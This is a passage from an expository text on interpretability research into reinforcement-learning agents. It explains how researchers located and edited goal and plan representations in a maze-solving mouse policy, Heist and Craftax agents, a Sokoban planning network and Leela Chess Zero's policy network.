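A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, each of which is roughly a map of the image. A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps while moving the cheese around and found 11 channels whose pattern moved with it. Channel 55, for instance, has positive values at the cheese's position and mostly negative values elsewhere.

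As with a probe, this alone does not show that the policy uses the channels, so Mini and colleagues tested them by activation patching, which they call resampling. They replaced the activations of the 11 channels in one maze with those from another. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are.

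Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore also carry information besides the position of the cheese, though that information has a weaker influence on the action.

A separate comparison, on 30 mazes, included a control with other channels. Here the measure was the average change in the action probabilities over every free square of the maze:

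| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place in the second maze | Cheese in a random place in the second maze |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the second maze mattered for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the others. All the changes were small, partly because most squares in a maze lie in corridors, where there is little to decide. However, the cheese-tracking channels changed behaviour more than the random ones even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have happened to select channels with a large influence on the output.

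Copying activations can change the mouse's actions without sending it to where the copied cheese had been. When the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually headed for the top right. This matches its response to real cheese, which it often ignores far from the training region. The channels seem to supply a position that later layers may or may not use.

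### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false position into them should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the 16-by-16 grid matching a chosen square, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, but not always. It was harder to steer to squares far from the route between the bottom-left and top-right corners.

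To measure this, they calculated how strongly a policy $\pi$ favours the direct route to a target. If the shortest route from the start takes $t$ steps, with action $a_i$ at square $s_i$, the normalised path probability is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring badly merely because multiplying many probabilities gives a small number. The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and averaged the results. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with a smaller edit (+1.0) to all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the 11 channels do not cover.

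These averages are not success rates. If every correct step on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. A mouse that makes a wrong move can still turn round and arrive later, so the true success rate is higher, but it can't be calculated from these averages. The averages also need to be compared with those for the unedited policy, which already favours some squares. Mini and colleagues made that comparison for an edit to seven of the channels and found that the edit raised the path probability at every distance from the usual route.

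The value of +5.5 is far outside the normal range, since channel 55 usually reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese's position. The researchers chose the larger value by hand on one maze because it worked better. It may have worked better because a single channel has to outweigh ten others that still respond to the actual maze. The resampling test doesn't have this problem, because every value it inserts comes from an ordinary run, although the combination of values may still be unusual.

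### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the policy with vectors made by subtracting one run from another. Write $A(m, c, s)$ for all 32,768 activations when the maze is $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $s$, with $\varnothing$ for no cheese. The cheese vector is

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_{\text{start}}) - A(m, \varnothing, s_{\text{start}}),$$

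and the intervention, applied wherever the mouse goes in that maze, is

$$A(m, c, s) \leftarrow A(m, c, s) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector. In 100 mazes, this lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, which suggests that merely disturbing the network does not explain the effect. Setting $\alpha = +1$ had almost no effect, though it might have been expected to make the mouse more drawn to the cheese.

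The top-right vector comes from two versions of a maze that differ in their walls. In the altered version $m^+$, an extra corridor leads to the extreme top-right square:

$$v_{\text{top-right}} = A(m^+, c, s_{\text{start}}) - A(m, c, s_{\text{start}}).$$

The study's main text reverses the order of this subtraction, but its appendix and Turner's post both use the order given here. Adding the vector in the original maze made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

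Turner tried different strengths of the top-right vector in one maze. At a strength of 0.5 the vector had a minor effect, at 1 it had a strong effect, and at 5 the effect was much the same as at 1. At 20 the mouse's behaviour broke down. A vector from one large maze often worked in another, but one from a very small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger maze.

Turner writes that he does not know why each vector works in only one direction. A simple explanation is that later layers respond to each feature only within limits. Suppose that a unit in a later layer has the output

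$$r = \min(1, \max(0, x)),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and that adding or subtracting the vector changes $x$ by 1:

| Feature | $r$ without edit | $r$ after adding the vector | $r$ after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, which is present in the maze | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Route to the extreme corner, which is absent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This reproduces both asymmetries. It also predicts that in mazes which already have a route to the extreme corner, subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the pull of the corner and adding it should have little effect. The limits are not the same in every network. In a network trained with cheese in a 6-by-6 region, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze Turner mentions.

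### Whether the edit removes the desire or the sight of the cheese

A mouse that ignores the cheese may no longer see it, meaning that information about the cheese's position doesn't reach the later layers, or may no longer want it, meaning that those layers don't turn the position into a tendency to go there.

There is a good argument that subtracting the cheese vector mainly affects seeing. Let $\delta(s)$ be the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is at $s$, so that the cheese vector is $\delta(s_{\text{start}})$. Subtracting it leaves

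$$A(m, c, s) - \delta(s_{\text{start}}) = A(m, \varnothing, s) + \big[\delta(s) - \delta(s_{\text{start}})\big].$$

At the starting square the bracket is zero, so the rest of the network receives the same activations as it would if there were no cheese. Elsewhere, the edit erases the cheese to the extent that the cheese's effect on the activations does not depend on the mouse's position. Up to this layer the network combines only neighbouring parts of the image, so an object can influence at most a 10-by-10 patch of each 16-by-16 channel. The bracket is therefore also zero when the cheese's patch overlaps neither the mouse's current patch nor its patch at the starting square.

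In two mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect on the mouse's behavior as removing the cheese, but in a third it did not. The vector from one maze also worked in a maze with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector does not reduce a general desire for cheese, since it should then have worked wherever the cheese was.

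Readers of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* raised the same issue about channel 55. One asked why the researchers called it part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by motivation he meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, and that this target follows the cheese when there is any. By this definition, changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is also changes its motivation. Peli Grietzer, another researcher on the project, added that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, and compared each channel to a perceptual gate.

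The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice. The reader doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a more capable agent, because it would be hard to know which false belief leads to which behaviour. Turner agreed. If the edit had instead changed something like the agent's values, one could expect the agent to find its own way to the new goal in situations the experimenter had not foreseen.

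Another reader expected the subtraction to work at almost any layer where the network was still decoding the image. Applied to the image itself, the subtraction would paint over the cheese. According to Turner's post, the team tried every available layer and chose the one that seemed interesting. A systematic comparison of layers would help test whether the edit only hides the cheese. If it does, it should work at least as well in earlier layers, where the mouse and the cheese affect fewer of the same activations.

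In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and values separately for a language model that moves through a grid containing a key, a locked door and a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model registered about its situation, and inferred from its choices how it valued each square. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way. Similarly, a mouse that ignores the cheese may still have detected it.

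### A test that would separate the two

The mouse's behaviour alone cannot show whether the policy fails to detect the cheese in a certain place or does not treat it as a goal there. The policy has only one use for the cheese, so both lead to the same movements. Like the CoinRun agent, the network has a critic, whose reward predictions allow a partial test. An experimenter could subtract the cheese vector and place the mouse at different distances from the cheese. If the critic's prediction still rose as the mouse came closer, and did so only when there was cheese, information about the cheese's position must have survived the edit. If the prediction did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because the critic may never have relied on the cheese, just as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun critic seemed to ignore coins.

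A better test needs an agent for which the cheese has two uses. Suppose that an agent learns in T-shaped mazes with the cheese at the end of one arm, on the left or right at random. In grey mazes the reward is for reaching the cheese. In green mazes it is for reaching the end of the other arm, so the agent must see the cheese in order to go away from it. Once the agent makes the right choice 95% of the time in both, the experimenter fixes its weights, computes a cheese vector in grey mazes for each of the two positions, and subtracts the matching one in mazes of both colours. The predictions are:

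| What the edit removes | Correct choices in grey mazes | Correct choices in green mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Sight of the cheese | 50% | 50% |
| Desire for the cheese | 50% | 95% |

A vector computed for cheese in the opposite arm would serve as a control. If the edit only hides cheese in a particular place, the mouse should still detect the real cheese under this control, though it might also respond as if cheese were missing from the empty arm. This is worth checking first in mazes without cheese.

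The third row could also mean that the network learned two separate cheese detectors, one for each colour of maze, and that the grey vector disables only one of them. To check, the experimenter could compute a second vector in green mazes and subtract it in grey ones. If each vector worked only in mazes of the colour it was computed in, separate detectors would be the more likely explanation. Either way, the result would apply to the new agent and would be only indirect evidence about the original mouse.

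### Agents with several possible targets

The maze policy has one kind of object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, applies similar methods to the game Heist, in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The thesis used a smaller network with five convolutional layers.

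In this network, the same channels responded to every kind of object, but at different levels. In a test maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Vectors like those used in the maze study gave much less control.

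The suggested explanation is that activations in this layer rise each time the agent collects something, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. If so, the agent behaves as though it had already dealt with the blue key, which is closer to a change in its beliefs than to a new preference for green keys. This does not explain the red key result, which the summary leaves open.

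Many of the edits to single activations in Heist also needed values above the 99.9th percentile of those in normal play, much like the +5.5 in channel 55. Setting the activations for parts of the maze to zero made the agent avoid those parts in every trial, whichever object they contained. The author considers this stronger evidence because zero is a normal value.

### An attempt that failed with probe vectors

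A later project tried to change the goals of an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The researcher trained linear probes to identify which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing, then used the probes' directions as steering vectors. The probes were accurate, but steering with these vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

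Probes trained on the raw observations, without the agent's network, were just as accurate. The researcher's interpretation was that what the agent sees and carries usually makes its next step obvious, so a probe can predict the likely goal even if the agent does not represent one. However, the failure does not rule out a goal representation. The agent might store its goal in a form that a linear probe cannot find, or the probe might have found a direction that predicts the goal without affecting the action, as in Emneby and colleagues' experiments with birth years.

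The difference in method may matter as much as the difference between the agents. The cheese vector comes from two inputs that differ only in the cheese, so it contains only what the cheese changes. A probe for "is about to gather coal" learns from many different situations and can pick up anything that tends to accompany coal. The maze target was also simpler, because it was a position the network could represent on a map, while a goal such as gathering coal involves a series of different actions.

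The researcher had more success changing the weights. After fine-tuning copies of the agent on other rewards, the researcher transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent, which then did as well on those rewards as the fine-tuned copies. The researcher thought the transplants strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals, and saw no sign of a general planner that could be given a new target. Because the transplanted weights came from further training, the result shows how few weights have to change to give this agent a new goal, but not what the original agent was pursuing.

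## The Sokoban agent that forms plans

A smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban gives much better evidence of planning than the Craftax agent did. In Sokoban, the player walks into boxes to push them onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board.

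*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. The version later researchers studied has three layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board, so every square has 32 activations in each layer. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass spreads information from every square to its neighbours.

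The agent learned from reward alone, without a simulator of the game or a built-in search procedure. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

### What the agent gains from time to think

Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave the network more passes over the same image. The agent then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. An agent with only fixed reflexes would have gained nothing from the delay. A recurrent network without the board-like layout did not improve.

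Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain from six steps of standing still. A follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reports that the extra steps raised the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty moves. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time.

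The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. In the 2024 study, making the agent stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the loops that normally occurred in the first five steps. The researchers also replaced individual loops with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves it had originally made after the loop for at least 30 steps, so the loops had mostly served to give the agent more time to compute.

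None of this shows what the network does with the time, and it might only be recognising more complicated patterns on the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests this with levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box onto its target first, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't finish the level. A network that works its way along the corridor should need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the 80 levels of each length, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

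This result doesn't show that the network compares alternatives. A search along the corridor would produce it, but so would almost any computation that spreads from square to square, because that would also take longer in a longer corridor.

### Reading a plan off each square

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They guessed that a network with this layout would store its plan square by square, and defined two properties that each square could have:

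- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will come the next time it steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves the square.

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These values describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label the squares only after running the whole episode.

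They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 activations $g$ at a single square. For each value $k$, the probe learns a vector $w_k$ and predicts the value with the highest score $w_k^\top g$. Such a probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the probe's F1 scores on the five values. Each F1 score accounts for both misses and false alarms. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 80% accurate but have a macro F1 of 0.18.

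*Model-Free Planning*, a post summarising the study, reports that the probes on the network scored above 0.8 for the agent's direction and above 0.86 for the boxes' direction. Probes trained on the raw observation scored 0.2 and 0.25, little better than always answering "never". In Craftax, by contrast, probes on the raw observation had done as well as probes on the network. The Sokoban comparison slightly favours the network, because a probe given only one square's contents cannot trace a route across the board. It still shows that the network has computed something about the future that can't be read from the square alone.

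Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional mistakes such as a missing step. To see how these routes develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 passes. The decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the passes. The board did not change during this time, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

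### Making the agent take the long way

The probes establish only a correlation, so Bush and colleagues used them to edit the plan. To make the network represent the square at $(x, y)$ as having value $k$, they added the probe's vector for that value to the activations there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

This raises the probe's score for value $k$ by $w_k^\top w_k = \lVert w_k \rVert^2$.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. To change this, they added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the square where the long route began, until the agent had made the first move along it. They counted an edit as successful only if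 the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones. The random ones still worked surprisingly often, probably because any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The random vectors' results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across five sets. Bush and colleagues had less success when they edited only the long route, especially with the agent's own route. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25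 designs, so they are not 200 independent tests.

A further experiment is harder to explain by avoidance. Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without time to think. At the corridor's entrance, they added a single vector representing the agent stepping into the corridor. In the second layer, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to solve the levels. Although the edit didn't specify what to do with the box beside the entrance, the agent moved it out of the way instead of pushing it into the entrance. The network apparently adjusted its plan for the box to fit the agent's new path. Editing the box's direction instead worked no better than using random vectors in the second layer, but it worked well in the third.

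All these levels were handmade and fairly simple. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits at about 24,000 moments in standard hard levels. They report that simply adding the probe's vector was not enough there. Instead, they made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raised the reading of a probe with vector $p$ to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - p^\top h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p.$$

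Multiplying both sides by $p^\top$ shows that the new reading is the larger of $\alpha$ and the old reading. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

Edits to a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures came from edits meant to make the agent push a box into a spot where it would obviously be stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping a box this way, the rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more lenient count.

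### Plans in single channels

A probe combines many activations and may include some that only correlate with the plan. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they did not need probes, because single channels already contain the plan. In one channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square.

All 96 channels were inspected by hand, and 59 were classified as path channels: 20 for box movement, 10 for agent movement, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, 8 represent the next action, 8 mainly mark the targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

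Several channels represent the same direction, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel represents the later move until the agent has made the earlier one, and then the short-term channel represents it.

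To check that the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased what a channel had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute its value from the current observation. This removed the channel's memory but not its part in the current computation. They measured how much the solve rate on medium levels fell relative to the unedited network:

| Channels whose memory the researchers erased | Fall in solve rate |
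|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random selection is the fairest comparison, because it has the same number of channels as the last row. Erasing the path channels' memory did about four times as much damage. The other channels may still be important despite the small effect in the last row. They include the next-action channels, and the network computes the next action afresh before every move, so erasing an old value does little harm.

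A separate test shows how much those channels matter. At 10,000 moments in ordinary levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations in one group of channels to make the agent take a different action, and recorded how often it did:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
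| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest rates are the least informative about planning because they come from channels that pass the chosen action to the output. Changing these channels overrides the decision after the network has made it. The 86.3% for the box channels is better evidence, since these channels describe where boxes will go and the rest of the network still has to turn that into a move. The rate for the agent channels is lower partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the box channels determine the move at those moments.

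Taufeeque and colleagues did most of this work on one trained network. They used an automatic labelling method to find similar channels in four other networks, which they had trained from different random starts.

### How a plan forms on a small board

Because the plan is stored in known channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights that connect those channels and work out how the network builds the plan. The board below simplifies one of their examples. B is the box, T is the target, # is a wall, and the numbers label empty squares. The surrounding floor is open, so the agent can reach any side of the box.

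```
B  1  2
3  #  4
5  6  T
```

The agent can push the box right twice and then down twice, through squares 1, 2 and 4, or down twice and then right twice, through squares 3, 5 and 6. The two routes are equally short. "Right on square 1" means that the channel for pushing a box right is active at square 1.

A plan starts when weights that respond to the image activate squares at the box and next to the target. At the box, both "right" and "down" become active, because a route could begin with either. The box can reach the target by a push down from square 4 or a push right from square 6, so "down" becomes active on 4 and "right" on 6.

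**Extending.** Other weights copy each activation one square further along its direction, forwards from the box and backwards from the target:

| | "Right" is active on | "Down" is active on |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | B, 6 | B, 4 |
| After one extension | B, 1, 5, 6 | B, 2, 3, 4 |

Both routes are now complete, because the parts that started at the box have met the parts that started at the target. Working from both ends takes about half as many extensions as working from one. The network can also turn a route where needed, but the weights for turning are smaller, so it tends to continue straight when it can. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the routes from extending past them.

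**Choosing.** At the box, "right" and "down" are both active, but the agent can push in only one direction. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a small lead grows. Suppose that the activations at B are $d = 0.60$ for "down" and $r = 0.50$ for "right", and that each pass changes them by the invented rule

$$d \leftarrow \max(0,\; 1.5d - 0.5r), \qquad r \leftarrow \max(0,\; 1.5r - 0.5d),$$

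with both updates using the old values. They become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15, and on the next pass "right" drops to zero. The plan is now to push the box down first.

In the real network, Taufeeque and colleagues watched two equally good routes develop in this way until one suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They changed these weights by hand, without further training, as Hilton and colleagues did with the CoinRun agent.

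If there is a wall on square 4, the route through squares 1 and 2 no longer leads to the target, and the agent prunes it. The path channels take negative values at walls, and the weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, from 4 to 2 to 1 to B. This weakens "right" at the box, so "down" wins even if it started with the lower activation.

To test this, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had a negative value. They reran these moments with the negative value made positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then kept its activation in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is not surprising, since negative values in the short-term channels also help to choose between directions. In one large level, the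 same change led the network to plan a route through a wall.

### What the edits left unchanged

On the small board, adding "never" to squares 3 and 5 and "right" to the box's square should send the box through squares 1, 2 and 4, and it would still end up on the target. Bush and colleagues' edits likewise changed the plan but not the criterion for a good plan. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level.

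The 2024 results suggest that the agent kept applying the criterion during the edits. It often didn't follow an edit that would have left a box in a dead end. When the researchers pushed it into a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one.

Bush and colleagues infer that the network's criterion for a plan is that it connects boxes to targets by feasible routes. Some of their evidence comes from levels in which the agent was missing from the board. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although nothing it did could move a box. In some of these levels it later lost the plan. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the network found another one. It switched routes in only some of the levels where a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. These are single examples, but the last one suggests that a completed route can meet the network's criterion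 even when a better one is available.

The training reward favoured short solutions because it penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network selects routes because they are short, using a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving out the last two squares of each. Both routes reached the target, and the network selected the longer one, which arrived with the stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network selected the shorter one.

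In this level at least, the network's choice of route depended on how soon and how strongly the route connected, not on its length. This normally favours short routes, since they need fewer extensions. The network thus behaves as if it valued short solutions, without representing their length. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, an estimate of how good each move is, and conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser. In 2024, they had found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans.

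### Whether the target channels could test the criterion

The experiment with the two routes revealed something about the criterion but didn't change it. The eight channels that mainly mark targets look like a place to try changing it. Ablating one of them changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels, but that channel also responds to boxes and to the agent's future positions, so the ablation doesn't show that the information about targets was responsible.

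A more precise test would use activation patching. On the small board, an experimenter could run the network with the target moved to square 2, copy the eight channels' activations, and insert them into a run where the image shows the target at T. If the network plans towards whatever these channels mark, the agent should push the box right twice and leave it on square 2. As a control, the experimenter could copy the same channels' activations from a run with the target at T but different walls elsewhere.

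If the box still went to T, the result would be hard to interpret. The network feeds the image into every layer on every pass, and the weights that start routes at targets respond to the image directly. The known role of the target channels is to help stop routes at the target, so patching them might change where routes end without changing where they begin. The experimenter could also replace the signal from the image, but this would come close to moving the target on the screen. In the 2024 study, edits based on a probe for which target the agent would fill next worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the lenient count.

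Even if the patch worked, it would change the location the network registers for a target but not what the network does with targets, much as a false position in channel 55 gave the mouse a new destination. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network with the same limitation. That network can be given many destinations because it can connect any two points in a maze, but this is nearly the only kind of goal it can have.

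In the Sokoban network, the criterion seems to lie largely in the weights that start routes at boxes and targets, extend them, and weaken those that hit walls. If so, editing activations can give these weights different targets but can't make them build a different kind of plan. For example, an experimenter who wanted the agent to keep boxes off the targets could erase the real targets from the activations and mark empty squares instead. This might work on one board, but the experimenter would have to choose new squares for every level, whereas an agent whose criterion had changed would find them itself.

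## The chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores the result

In Sokoban, editing the network's plan usually changed the agent's route. A much larger chess network also works out future moves, but its final move sometimes conflicts with them.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search. The search tries out sequences of moves, while the network guides which moves to explore and evaluates the resulting positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the policy network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Without the search, any look-ahead has to happen inside the network, in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search, far better than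 most amateurs.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A transformer language model keeps separate activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and Leela's network does the same for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, attention heads move information between squares, then a feed-forward step processes each square by itself. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the activations at the squares involved.

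The original network also takes the seven previous positions as input, which makes editing the board awkward. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy to work without them and ran their interventions on that copy. It played as well as the original, and a later study found much the same effects with the original weights.

### Choosing the puzzles and the corruptions

In these studies a "move" is one turn by one player, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second to the opponent. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line. They wanted positions that were hard to solve without look-ahead, and used a weaker network with only 390,000 parameters to find them. They kept a puzzle if:

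- the weaker network gave none of the player's moves in the line more than 10% probability,
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and
- the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move.

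For activation patching, each puzzle also needs a second, "corrupted" position to copy activations from. The choice of this position determines what patching can find. If the corruption were an enemy pawn attacking the square where the player wants to move, patching would mostly find the parts of the network that detect attacked squares, which a network with no look-ahead also needs.

Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidate positions per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly changed the weaker network's, then chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. The chosen alteration therefore affects Leela's output much more than the weaker network's. Look-ahead may not explain this gap, since a larger network may also recognise more complicated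 patterns in the current position.

### Evidence from the square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move that had a probability of 50%, the odds fall from 1 to $e^{-1.88} = 0.153$, and the probability becomes

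$$\frac{0.153}{1 + 0.153} = 0.13.$$

A move that started at 90% would fall to 58%.

The comparison used the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the square where the first move lands. The average effect was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

The important square also changed across layers, from the corrupted square in early layers to the third move's target in middle layers and the first move's target in late layers. Something must therefore carry information from the third move's square to the first move's, and one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), appears to do part of this. Each head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ attention entries, which determine how much information each square receives from each other square, and the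 network has about 1.5 million entries in total. Zeroing only L12H12's entry from the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to work out what the future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they took the heads matching the piece that would make the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces had little effect. One would expect this if the network considers which squares a rook would attack from h4 before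 the rook moves there.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's target square $t_3$ from the activations $h$ and the first move's target square $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

$U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned, and the softmax runs over the 64 squares. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the network represents the future move and uses it.

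### How far ahead, and along how many lines

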